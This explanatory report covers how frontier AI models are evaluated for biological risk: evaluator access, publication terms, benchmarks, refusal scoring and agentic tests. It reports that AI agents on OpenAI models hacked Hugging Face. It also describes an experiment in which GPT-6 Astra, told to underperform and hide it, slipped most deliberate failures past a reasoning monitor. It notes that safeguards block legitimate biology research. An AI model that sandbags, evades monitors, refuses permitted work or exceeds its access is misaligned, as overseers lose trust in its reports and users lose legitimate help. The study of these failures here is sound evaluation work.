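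Smaller donors don't always fund biology either. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) records five grants totaling a little over $1 million. Three of them, worth $763,000 together, support AI evaluation, but they pay for tests of manipulation and a common format for reporting results. The common format could still help biology evaluations, because the same model can score differently on the same benchmark under different testing conditions, and many published results omit those conditions.

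An evaluator funded entirely by philanthropy can pay for a better test and the people to run it, but still needs the developer's permission to test a model before its release. That permission comes with terms that donors cannot negotiate away.

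## What outside testers may see and publish

A developer's terms cover what an outside evaluator may see and publish. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) divide what evaluators are given into access to the model, information about it, and time. They argue that outside evaluators often get little of all three, which makes their results less reliable. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not define the term.

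### Levels of access to a model

Anyone with an account can test the public product, which runs with the developer's safeguards. This is the right version for finding out what an ordinary user could obtain today, but it is a poor way to learn what the model can do, because testers can't tell from a refusal whether the model could have answered correctly.

If a model answers 40 of 100 virology questions correctly, gets 10 wrong and refuses 50, a tester who counts refusals as errors will report a score of 40%. But the model might have known the answer to every question it refused, so its ability could be anywhere from 40% to 90%. Anthropic passes most biology research tasks given to Claude Fable 5.2 on to an older model, so a tester who missed the switch could publish the older model's score under the newer one's name. Tests of a public product also happen only after people have started using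 it.

A tester who gets a pre-release checkpoint can report faults in time for the developer to fix them before release. But the tester doesn't know whether the checkpoint matches the model the public will get, since the developer may keep training it or change its filters.

The tools that testers give a model also affect its results. In 2024 the bodies now called CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute ran their first joint pre-release test, on an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that the model scored below human experts on biology research questions, but beat them in some instances when it had bioinformatics tools, which biologists use to analyze data.

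Outside testers used to get early access to models less often than many people assumed. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, evaluated GPT-4 and Claude 2 before their release in the first half of 2023. METR then seemed to have no special access for about a year, according to *AI companies aren't really using external evaluators*, a 2024 post on the blog AI Lab Watch.

Developers can also supply a checkpoint with the filters off. Filters check what goes into a model and what comes out, so without them the only refusals left are those the developer trained into the model, and the tester can see whether these would hold if an attacker got past the filters. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra this way and found a weakness that it could not have found in the full product, which refused every request. When the model itself is trained to refuse, however, the tester still can't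 tell what it could have answered.

A helpful-only model has no trained refusals. In the example above, a tester using one would get answers to the 50 missing questions and could report a single score instead of a range. A helpful-only model is the best version for judging whether a model has reached a capability threshold. Testing it doesn't show how much of that ability an attacker could get from the public product, because that depends on the safeguards. Estimating the real danger requires testing the model both with and without them.

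Even on a helpful-only model, a low score is weaker evidence than a high one, because the tester may not have gotten the model's best performance. If a model succeeds at a task one time in ten, a single attempt will probably miss the ability. Ten independent attempts would produce at least one success about 65% of the time. With a short testing window, testers can make fewer attempts and have less time to find the prompts and tools that suit the model.

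Limits on computing resources can also make a test understate a model's ability. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* describes a likely case in one of that model's automated tests, which involved modeling and designing RNA sequences. Human participants could spend up to two or three hours. The model had two hours of tool use, a graphics processor and one million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The reviewers estimate that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources.

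### Internal documents and staff

An evaluator with access to a developer's documents and staff can check the developer's argument as well as the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, an example from outside biology, examines part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. That report relied heavily on unpublished evidence, such as internal test suites and a survey of how staff use models. METR assessed, among other things, whether the evidence adequately supported the claims Anthropic based on it. A biology reviewer could do the same with the graders' notes from an uplift study or the records of what the filters blocked. Staff can also explain what the documents leave out, such as why the company dropped a test.

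A reviewer who starts from the developer's evidence may still miss whatever the developer didn't measure or hand over. METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, had this problem in the summer of 2026, when they investigated how AI agents running on OpenAI's models hacked the software company Hugging Face. They planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the researchers had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

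### The dispute over publication

Evaluators who work inside a developer learn things that competitors would like to know, so deeper access led to an argument about publishing. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators, meaning outsiders who work inside a developer with an employee's level of access. He said they should be free to publish their key findings without editorial control. OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised employee-level access, and within days OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors. Later that month AI executives and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page document that includes independent evaluation but no rules for how to do it.

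In private, both companies were asking for more control than that. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks, who said that as late as October 5 Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict editorial control over what evaluators could publish. The companies wanted this because they feared that members of an embedded team might take trade secrets to a rival. The two sides discussed having employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one company from working at another at the same time.

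The worry is reasonable, since there are few qualified evaluators and METR has worked inside both companies. Its *How we protect confidential information* (2026) lists precautions such as security tests at least once a year and automated alerts that go to someone more senior if unresolved for 12 hours. These precautions make theft harder, but they can't do much about what a researcher remembers after changing jobs.

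However, some trade secrets are also evidence about risk. Suppose a developer claims to have removed dangerous virology from its training data. A precise account of what it removed, and how, might help a competitor build a better filter, but a reviewer would need that account to judge whether the claim is true. If the developer alone decides what counts as confidential, it can cut the most important evidence and still truthfully say that it did not change the conclusions.

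More than 200 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter saying that evaluators need, at minimum, independent control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. On October 14 METR made a more detailed proposal, under which developers would allow private interviews with staff and timely publication. Companies could still withhold some information, as long as evaluators could disclose redactions and limits on their access.

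Anthropic told Reuters that the account of its demands did not fit all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it wanted only the right to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions. Reuters also saw an example of a contract that developers already use, which can stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

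Informal pressure that no contract term would prevent can also affect what testers publish. METR and Redwood said that, apart from OpenAI's redactions of nonpublic information, their report left out nothing important to their conclusions about the Hugging Face incident. But they also said that they had worried about deterring developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents, and that this influenced how they wrote, edited and redacted the report.

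### Anthropic's three tiers

By October 8 the talks between Anthropic and some evaluators had become easier. A week later Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had started work with employee-like access. Anthropic explained that it could not publish all safety-relevant information because some of it would help malicious actors and some was commercially sensitive. It said evaluators would see more of this information and report their conclusions to the public.

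Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* and Reuters describe the three levels of access that Anthropic is developing:

| Tier | Access | Publication | Evaluators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | Narrow investigations, with whatever access Anthropic grants | Only with Anthropic's approval | SecureBio |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can require redactions | None named |
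| Third | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk-assessment staff have | Similar to the second tier | METR |

Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consultancy Accenture, and is talking to Hugging Face. These partnerships are at an early stage.

Six METR employees have Anthropic hardware, office space and access to internal systems. Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on the same risks. The six may not see customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture (the design of the network), though Anthropic says it will generally try to share details of the architecture when the stakes justify it. METR keeps the team separate, so its researchers on other Anthropic projects cannot see this work.

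Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only within narrow categories that it set in advance. METR may say publicly that a redaction went too far, without revealing what was removed.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), from the following month, illustrates how much a company can remove under terms like these. It examines how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could share its highest-level conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing, but they can't check the reasoning themselves.

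SecureBio has much weaker terms. It published a pilot review of an earlier Anthropic risk report and is now reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August 2026 report. It normally publishes its own account next to a developer's, but in the first tier it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic says newer partners should start with less access and narrower publication rights until they have shown that they can keep secrets and have the necessary skills and resources. It says it will consider expanding both for SecureBio after this review.

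That explanation is plausible for a first look at internal evidence, although SecureBio has been testing models for years. As a result, Anthropic has the most control over publication in biology, where information hazards are already another reason to withhold material. A passage might be cut from a biology review because it is an information hazard, a trade secret, or embarrassing, and readers can't tell which. SecureBio could help by stating the reason for each cut, and Anthropic could agree to that without putting anyone at risk. The right to dispute a redaction publicly, which would deter cuts made to avoid embarrassment, comes only with the second tier.

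### What OpenAI and Google DeepMind offer

OpenAI announced its own embedded program on November 16, 2026. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as participants. None of them is a biosecurity organization, and the work mainly concerns whether models behave as their developer intends and whether monitoring would catch them if they didn't. Depending on the assessment, participants may see checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the staff responsible, according to the announcement, as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

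The details are more restrictive than Altman's promise. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI chooses which employees they may talk to and can withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. Apollo can't publish something it learned from an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* collects these terms and those for a six-week assessment by Transluce, which can't publicly share results about internal-only models.

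Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem to be allowed to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Mikita Balesni, a former OpenAI safety researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, had asked colleagues why the company was negotiating over small improvements in access when Altman had already promised far more, and none had a good answer.

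OpenAI still mainly lets biosecurity evaluators test individual models before release. These tests can go quite deep, since SecureBio has received versions with the filters off and CAISI has received one with reduced refusals. But OpenAI does not appear to have offered a biology evaluator the access to internal records and staff that Apollo now has. Without that access, an evaluator could find that a model is dangerous but be unable to check how OpenAI weighed the finding.

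Google DeepMind does not appear to have published any terms for biosecurity evaluators. SecureBio lists it among the companies that cite SecureBio's evaluations, which could mean that SecureBio had early access to a model, that Google's own staff ran a test SecureBio wrote, or something in between.

The best public evidence comes from outside biosecurity. In early 2026 Google joined Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI in letting METR test internal models, read the reasoning the models write before answering, and review unpublished evidence about whether AI agents might cause harm inside a company. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies could decide what unpublished evidence became public but had no editorial control over METR's conclusions. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* adds that the companies saw a draft a week before publication, to notify them rather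 than to seek their approval. METR also offered them a "silent exit", apparently a way to withdraw without a public announcement, and acknowledged that it designed the pilot partly to keep good relationships with them. Google has accepted fairly open terms at least once, and could offer them to a biosecurity organization.

Even government testers rely on the developer's willingness to give them access. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic declined in September 2026 to submit its latest model to the UK AI Security Institute, and that this led to fears in Britain that only Washington would get to review the most advanced models. The institute later tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Mythos 5.2, as it reported that December in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*.

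### Trusted access for biologists

Like outside evaluators, biologists often need more than the public product. Their intent is seldom clear from their questions, so developers with trusted-access programs vet the person or organization instead. They then give approved applicants a model that refuses less, such as Anthropic's Mythos or OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind.

Safeguards on the public models clearly obstruct legitimate research. Anthropic's 85% cut in biology blocks on Fable 5 gives an idea of the scale. Assuming people kept sending the same requests, the company decided it could do without roughly 85 of every 100 earlier blocks. The remaining restrictions cover virology and toxicology, where many biosecurity researchers work, so the people with the best reasons to ask are probably still among the most affected. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei counts aggressive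 biology filtering among the safety decisions that the company made at its own expense.

It is much harder to tell how well trusted access repairs the damage, because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI seems to publish how many biologists apply, how long they wait or how many it rejects. A large institute with a biosafety office can document who it is and what it does. A researcher working alone, or at a small laboratory in a country the developer knows little about, would probably find that harder, even with an equally good project. Looser vetting would help such researchers but would also make it easier for an attacker to pose as a scientist. Developers also need to keep monitoring users after approving them, because someone could steal a vetted account or an approved user could turn out to be dangerous.

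Trusted access is also a poor substitute for an evaluator's access. A vetted biologist gets a released model for ordinary research, possibly with some safeguards still on. If the model refuses some questions, the tester again gets a range instead of a score. Using the same account to test the public safeguards could make them look weaker than they are, because it might answer questions that the public product would block.

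## Tests of biological knowledge

An evaluator with access to a model usually begins by asking it questions. For the research group Epoch AI, Ho and Berg (2025) reviewed developers' model cards in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*. They found that knowledge benchmarks made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. These benchmarks are popular because they are easy to rerun and their scores can be compared across companies and over time. But the scores mean little to readers who don't know where the questions came from, which experts took the same test, and how the scorer treated refusals.

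### Building the Virology Capabilities Test

The best-known benchmark in this field is SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), a set of 322 questions about laboratory problems. SecureBio's paper *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how the team made the test.

The team chose virology methods with dual-use potential, plus some closely related ones. It left out general molecular and cell biology, as well as a small amount of virology that it judged too hazardous. The test therefore covers only standard methods that researchers use for legitimate work. This makes the questions safer to handle, but it also means that the VCT measures skills closely related to the most dangerous ones, not those skills themselves.

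SecureBio then recruited virologists with at least a year of graduate-level research experience, and the average was almost six years. Many joined through cold emails, and others joined after the team talked to dozens of virologists at the annual meeting of the American Society for Virology. In total, 68 experts wrote more than 500 questions based on their own lab work. Each question describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next.

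According to undated SecureBio guidance for contributors to what seems to be the same project, writers earned a fee for each completed question and $200 for recruiting another specialist who supplied at least five good ones. They could not use AI models to draft questions, because anything typed into a chatbot might end up in its training data.

Other experts reviewed and edited every question without knowing who had written it. People without virology training then tried to answer the questions using web search, and SecureBio dropped any that they could solve, to keep the test focused on help that a search engine can't give. More than a third of the submissions were removed during review and testing. Of the 322 remaining questions, 221 contain an image and 101 are text only.

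### The expert baseline

A score on the test is hard to interpret without a human baseline, so SecureBio had 36 virologists answer questions from it that matched their stated specialties. On average, they got 22.1% right.

That is surprisingly low for people working within their own specialties, and the testing conditions explain some of it. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a 2026 study that used the same question format, describes typical rules, under which experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. In a real lab, a virologist who is stuck would ask a colleague.

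The answer key is also only what a few virologists agreed on, so a specialist's low score partly measures how often they disagree with those virologists. SecureBio thinks models do well because they were trained on fragments of advice from papers, forums and patents, which together resemble the advice of many specialists. If so, it is fairer to compare models with a group of experts, as in the study that Open Philanthropy funded.

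Each expert saw different questions, so SecureBio compares a model with each person on the questions that person saw. OpenAI's o3 model scored 43.8% on the whole test and beat 34 of the 36 virologists (94%) on their own questions. With only 36 virologists, each one can change a model's percentile by almost three points.

### Turning answers into a score

Each question in the multiple-choice version of the VCT comes with four to ten statements, and the model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Under this exact-match scoring, random guessing would rarely succeed, with odds of one in 16 for four statements and one in 1,024 for ten.

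Exact-match scoring also makes experts look worse than they are. Suppose every question has six statements and a person judges each one correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. Their chance of getting the whole question right is *p*⁶. Someone who is right about 78% of individual statements would score about 23%, while someone who is right about 91% of them would score about 57%. The gap between the experts' 22% and a leading model's 58% is real, but it could come from a much smaller gap in accuracy on individual statements.

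Small technical choices change scores too. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) tests 13 models whose weights anyone can download. The instructions showed the answer format with a placeholder that began with a dollar sign, and some models copied the dollar sign into their answers. The scoring software treated those answers as missing, so Reflection AI removed the symbol before scoring to give models credit for what they knew.

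Small differences between scores also call for caution. SecureBio tested a GPT-5.5 checkpoint on the VCT at least ten times and reported 52.0%, plus or minus 0.3 points. A margin that small can only reflect variation between runs. A different set of 322 equally hard questions could easily change the score by about 3 points, and on a 100-question test the change could easily be about 5 points. Comparing two models on the same questions removes some of this noise, but a one-point lead is still weak evidence that one model knows more.

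### What to do about refusals

Take an invented test of 100 questions. A model refuses 35 of them and answers 45 of the other 65 correctly. The evaluator can report three scores:

- 45%, counting each refusal as a wrong answer
- 69%, leaving refusals out (45 divided by 65)
- 80%, counting each refusal as a right answer (45 plus 35)

The 45% is the score a user would get from this version of the model without trying to get around its refusals. The 69% is the refusal-corrected score, which SecureBio often reports. It is an estimate of what the model knows, calculated as if the model would have done equally well on the questions it refused. The estimate could be too high or too low, because models mostly refuse questions that sound dangerous, and those may be harder or easier than the rest. The 80% is an upper limit, which the model would reach only if it knew the answer to every question it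 refused.

A refusal-corrected score becomes unreliable when a model refuses most of the test. According to SecureBio's GPT-5.5 report, Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions in one pathogen benchmark and scored higher than the GPT-5.5 checkpoint on the rest. That benchmark has about 100 questions, so Claude Opus 4's corrected score depends on fewer than ten. SecureBio fades such results on its charts as a warning.

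In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the model scores 55.8% on SecureBio's virology questions, or 63.1% if refusals count as correct. The difference implies that it refused about 7% of the questions, which would put its score on the rest at about 60%. OpenAI uses the upper limit, which counts refusals as correct, when it decides whether a model needs stronger safeguards.

On the private test that OpenAI built with Gryphon Scientific, whether GPT-6 Astra exceeds the threshold depends on how refusals are counted. The threshold is 80%, the score experts reach when their most common response counts as their answer. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3%, or 90% after the adjustment, which counts refusals as correct. On a 60-question test, that amounts to 38 right answers and 16 refusals, and leaving out the refusals would give 86%.

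Counting refusals as successes is a sensible precaution, but it can make a model trained to refuse more often appear more capable. OpenAI acknowledges this and attributes most of the large increases in Astra's adjusted scores to safety training. Testing a helpful-only model avoids the problem.

### Other benchmarks

SecureBio has since built three more tests. Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, describe all three as non-public.

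The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) has 200 questions about methods that an expert panel considered essential in any molecular biology lab. It mostly provides context, because someone who can't do routine work is unlikely to manage harder work. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) has 100 questions about lab work on a few pathogens that experts consider especially open to misuse. Both use the VCT's question format, but without images.

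The 96 questions in World Class Bio (WCB) instead require written answers, and each has a rubric listing what the answer must and must not contain. The questions draw on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have, some of it unpublished. SecureBio designed the test to detect when a model could stand in for a PhD scientist with rare expertise, a capability close to Anthropic's CB-2 threshold. The drawback of written answers is that WCB scores depend partly on the graders. Reflection AI used three AI models as graders and went with the majority.

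SecureBio's pathogen questions mainly concern viruses, while the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark, by Nemesys Insights, covers bacteria. A model's virology score is a poor predictor of its knowledge of bacteria because the organisms and lab methods differ.

LAB-Bench, from FutureHouse, is a broad set of multiple-choice questions about the everyday work of a biology researcher, such as reading figures and handling DNA sequences. One part, ProtocolQA, uses published lab protocols with a mistake inserted, and the test-taker must choose how to fix the result. Ho and Berg consider the VCT much more informative about risk. They point out that inserted mistakes may not resemble real ones, and that an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

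OpenAI made ProtocolQA harder by removing the answer choices from 108 of its questions. It then tested 19 scientists with PhDs and set its threshold at 54%, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, or 45.4% with refusals counted as successes. Of the four tests OpenAI uses for its High threshold, this is the only one Astra failed, even though ProtocolQA was originally one of the less demanding benchmarks. Much of the difficulty probably comes from having to write an answer instead of recognizing one.

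RAND has run the same biology and chemistry tests on many models under the same conditions, which makes the results comparable. According to *BioTIER* (2026), RAND found that leading models have substantial expertise that could have dual uses. *Reasoning4Sciences* (2026), a survey of AI in the sciences, reports that RAND has also developed automated grading for biological knowledge tests. The survey also describes a separate comparison of 27 models on eight biology benchmarks, including the text-only part of the VCT and two parts of LAB-Bench. Several models matched or beat experts on two of the older tests.

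These comparisons provide information that developers don't, because one company rarely runs another's private tests. But they go out of date quickly, and Ho and Berg note that some don't name the models they compare. SecureBio now runs a public dashboard that covers models from nine companies, uses identical settings for each test, and adds new models as they appear.

### The scores

The table compares the experts' results with those of three OpenAI models and the best open-weight model on each test. The GPT-5.5 figures come from SecureBio's test of a pre-release checkpoint in April 2026. The GPT-5.6 Sol figures are SecureBio's results for the strongest configuration for each test, as reported in OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). The GPT-6 Astra figures are SecureBio's results from that model's September 2026 system card and exclude refusals. The open-weight scores and most of the expert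 scores come from Reflection AI's report.

| Test | Experts | GPT-5.5 checkpoint | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Best open-weight model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VCT | 22.1% (mean) | 52.0% | 53.5% | 57.8% | – |
| VCT-v2 | 21.1% (text only) | – | – | 57.7% | 56.4% (GLM-5.2, text only) |
| MBCT | Median below 33% | 56.2% | 60.0% | – | 59.3% (Kimi K3) |
| HPCT | Median below 31% | 64.7% | 68.4% | 65.9% | 61.0% (Beam) |
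| WCB | Mean below 14% | 53.2% | 68.3% | 61.6% | 47.9% (Kimi K3) |

VCT-v2 is a newer edition of the virology test with 279 questions, 107 of them text only.

Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, was the first model to beat the median virologist on the VCT. The GPT-5.5 checkpoint beat every expert on the VCT, MBCT and HPCT. On WCB it beat all but one, who had answered only two questions. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* ranks GPT-5.6 Sol above every expert on all four tests.

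Newer models don't always score higher. In SecureBio's like-for-like comparison in the Astra card, GPT-6 Astra scored 61.6% on WCB, down from 67.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The difference is about six questions. Astra's score excludes the questions it refused, so the two models may have been graded on somewhat different questions.

The open-weight results worry me more than the order of OpenAI's models. All 13 models in Reflection AI's comparison beat the expert reference on HPCT, and the lowest scored 48.3%. People can download these models and run them without a developer's filters or monitoring, so restricting access to the best commercial models can't make this knowledge unavailable. On WCB, however, OpenAI's recent models lead by 14 points or more. Some of that lead could come from different graders and from Reflection AI's scores counting refusals as errors, but I doubt these differences explain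 all of it.

### Two scores for GPT-5.5

GPT-5.5 appears to have two scores on WCB. SecureBio reported 53.2% for the checkpoint it tested in April. In July, it reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 68%, about nine points above GPT-5.5, which implies about 59% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 card lists GPT-5.5's score as 59.7%.

Neither organization explains the 6.5-point difference. Refusals can account for only part of it. The checkpoint refused 4.9% of the questions, and if those were scored as errors, excluding them would raise the score from 53.2% to about 56%. Variation between runs, at 0.6 points either way, is too small to explain the rest.

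The software around the model is another possible explanation. SecureBio ran GPT-5.6 Sol inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which might have helped it work through hard questions. But Sol scored about 68% on WCB with or without Codex, so Codex probably didn't make much difference for GPT-5.5 either.

The remaining possible explanations are the model and the grading. The April score comes from a checkpoint that SecureBio had for a week before release, while the July comparison was with GPT-5.5 as OpenAI's previous flagship, presumably the finished version. OpenAI may have improved the model in between, or SecureBio may have changed its settings or its grader. I suspect a later version of the model explains most of the remaining gap, but the published numbers aren't enough to confirm this.

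GPT-5.6 Sol improved by about 9 points if measured from a baseline of 59.7%, and by 15 if measured from 53.2%. The smaller figure is better to use because SecureBio chose that comparison itself and was more likely to have tested both models the same way.

### Leaked questions and holdout sets

A benchmark stops measuring ability once a model has been trained on the answers. This can happen without anyone cheating, for example if someone posts a few questions online or a developer's records of a test end up in later training data.

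In its guidance for question writers, SecureBio promised to keep the questions apart from AI developers and not to make the test open access. The first promise has become harder to keep because SecureBio now licenses its tests to several developers, and OpenAI runs the virology questions itself. Licensing lets developers run the tests before releasing a model, but each copy adds to the risk of a leak.

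An evaluator can detect leaked test questions by keeping some questions private, as a holdout set. Suppose an evaluator shares 300 questions with developers and keeps 50 equally difficult ones private. If a model scores 60% on the shared questions and 40% on the private ones, it was probably trained on some of the shared ones. A gap of 5 points would be too small to suggest a leak, because chance can easily move a score on 50 questions by 7 points.

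Holdout sets also become slightly less private with each test, unless the developer agrees not to keep the questions. Commercial models run on the developer's own computers, so an evaluator has to send the private questions there to test a model.

Replacing a test's questions can similarly help show whether a model has memorized them. GPT-6 Astra scored 57.8% on the original VCT and 57.7% on VCT-v2, which is mildly reassuring because a model that had memorized the older questions should have done better on them. The comparison works only if most of the VCT-v2 questions are new and about as hard as the originals.

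A model could also score too low by underperforming on purpose, so a low score is reassuring only if the model was trying. When OpenAI told GPT-6 Astra to underperform on a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told the model to hide what it was doing, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the questions it had deliberately failed, compared with nearly all of them for GPT-5.6 Sol. The experiment doesn't show that any model has secretly failed a biology test without being told to.

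### When models outscore the experts

Cai (2025), in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, called many of the field's biology tests nearly saturated, meaning that models have so little room left to improve that their scores no longer distinguish them. By that standard, the VCT is still worth using, because the best score in the table is below 60%.

It is much less useful for deciding about safeguards, however. OpenAI's threshold on the virology questions is 31%, roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%. Leading models have been above the threshold for two years, so a developer can't use the test to determine which of them needs more protection. OpenAI is considering retiring two of its other tests for the High threshold, the Gryphon test and TroubleshootingBench. TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions about unpublished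 lab protocols, and Astra scored 48.4% on it against a threshold of 36.4%.

Harder questions from experts will help only for a while. SecureBio has already noticed cases where models consistently disagree with the answer key, and it is no longer obvious that the key is right. If the key were wrong on 5% of the questions, a perfect model would score 95% and appear to have room to improve. Seth Donoughe, who led SecureBio's AI group, argues in his farewell post, *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, that experts cannot supply correct answers for models that know more than they do.

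Donoughe's preferred solution is to ask models to predict the results of real experiments, so that the experimental data determine which answers are right. OpenAI has begun to do this. In one of its new tests for the Critical threshold, it gives a model the effects of about half of 411 small changes to a human protein and asks it to predict the unpublished results for the rest. A perfect score is 1. OpenAI set a provisional threshold of 0.60 after surveying 14 outside experts, and GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40. Models still have plenty of room to improve on this kind of test, but Donoughe concedes that it can't measure the value of a new idea or a choice of research direction, which might take years to become clear.

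Even a perfect test of knowledge would not cover the physical work of an attack, which takes equipment, materials and practical skill that a written answer does not supply. Cai notes that the VCT measures only a single reply, while someone with a failing experiment would ask follow-up questions and try again. Asking a good question also takes some expertise, although SecureBio points out that the same models can teach a beginner enough to ask one.

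Ho and Berg conclude that a poor score on these tests is good evidence that a model adds little danger, while a high score is ambiguous. I agree, so the tests become less useful every year as fewer models score poorly. Donoughe would give high scores more weight. In SecureBio's experience, scientists overestimate both their own abilities and how hard it is to put their know-how into words, so models may be able to learn more of their skill than they believe. Deciding between these views requires experiments with people doing lab work.

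## Tests of AI agents and of safeguards

Agentic tests measure whether a model can do work such as planning an experiment or writing the software to run it. A model that can diagnose a failed experiment may still be unable to do these things. SecureBio has built three agentic tests for biology: ABC-Bench, ABLE and, with the UK AI Security Institute, ReproBAIT. Another SecureBio test, BioTIER, measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests and still answers harmless ones.

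### How an agentic test runs

In one task from *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), the agent must write a program that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA, a routine job in molecular biology. The agent gets written instructions, a description of the robot and a list of the starting materials. It can run code, search the web, read the manual for the DNA kit and test its program on the manufacturer's simulator. Software called a harness carries the model's commands to these tools and returns the results, so the model can read an error message and try again.

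After the agent submits its program, a scoring script checks whether the code runs and whether the volumes, reagents and incubation are correct. Each correct item adds to a score between 0 and 1. Automatic scoring is fast and applies the same criteria to every model, which helps because one attempt is weak evidence of ability and tests need to be repeated. Liu and colleagues ran each model ten times per task. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 0.51 on the robot task with a standard error of 0.14, so even ten runs give only a rough estimate of its ability.

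For comparison, the team paid biologists $200 per task to do the same work without AI, and gave them up to five hours for each task. The biologists had PhDs or equivalent experience and had programmed in Python for at least two years.

A second ABC-Bench task is to design DNA fragments that a supplier could make and that would join into a given sequence. The scores in the table exclude refused attempts.

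| | Fragment design | Share refused | Robot program |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts (mean) | 0.33 | – | 0.20 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71 | 52% | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00 | 58% | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.94 | 0% | 1.00 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 28% | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0% | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 1% | 0.73 |

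The remaining task concerns DNA synthesis screening. In SecureBio's tests, a helpful-only version of GPT-5.6 Sol set a new high score on it, while the safeguarded launch version refused the task.

The experts scored low partly because every task required Python. A biologist designing DNA fragments would normally use a dedicated program instead of writing one, and several experts lost points through coding mistakes. The experts also worked from older instructions, which contained more biological hints, while the models had a revised version of the robot task. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* acknowledges that models outperformed people most consistently at coding. The results are good evidence that agents can do this work, but weaker evidence that they understand the biology better than the experts do.

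### Designing proteins

*Agentic BAIM-LLM Evaluation (ABLE)* (Cai, Jeyapragasan and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a general-purpose model can operate specialized biological AI tools. It divides a dual-use protein-design project into nine tasks. In the first, the agent plans the whole project. The other eight cover finding and preparing a protein's structure, deciding what to change, choosing and running design software, and judging the results. The team withheld the name of the protein and the property the agent had to alter.

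Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro did best of the 15 models. Both had perfect scores in all ten runs on four tasks, which involved looking up information, preparing a file and selecting suitable software. They did much worse at working out a design strategy, scoring 0.20 and 0.30.

Gemini 3 Pro was the only model to get a perfect score at least once on each of the eight execution tasks. That sounds close to completing the project, but the chance of doing all eight in a row is the product of the separate success rates. Four of those rates were perfect, so only the other four lower the result:

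0.3 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.027

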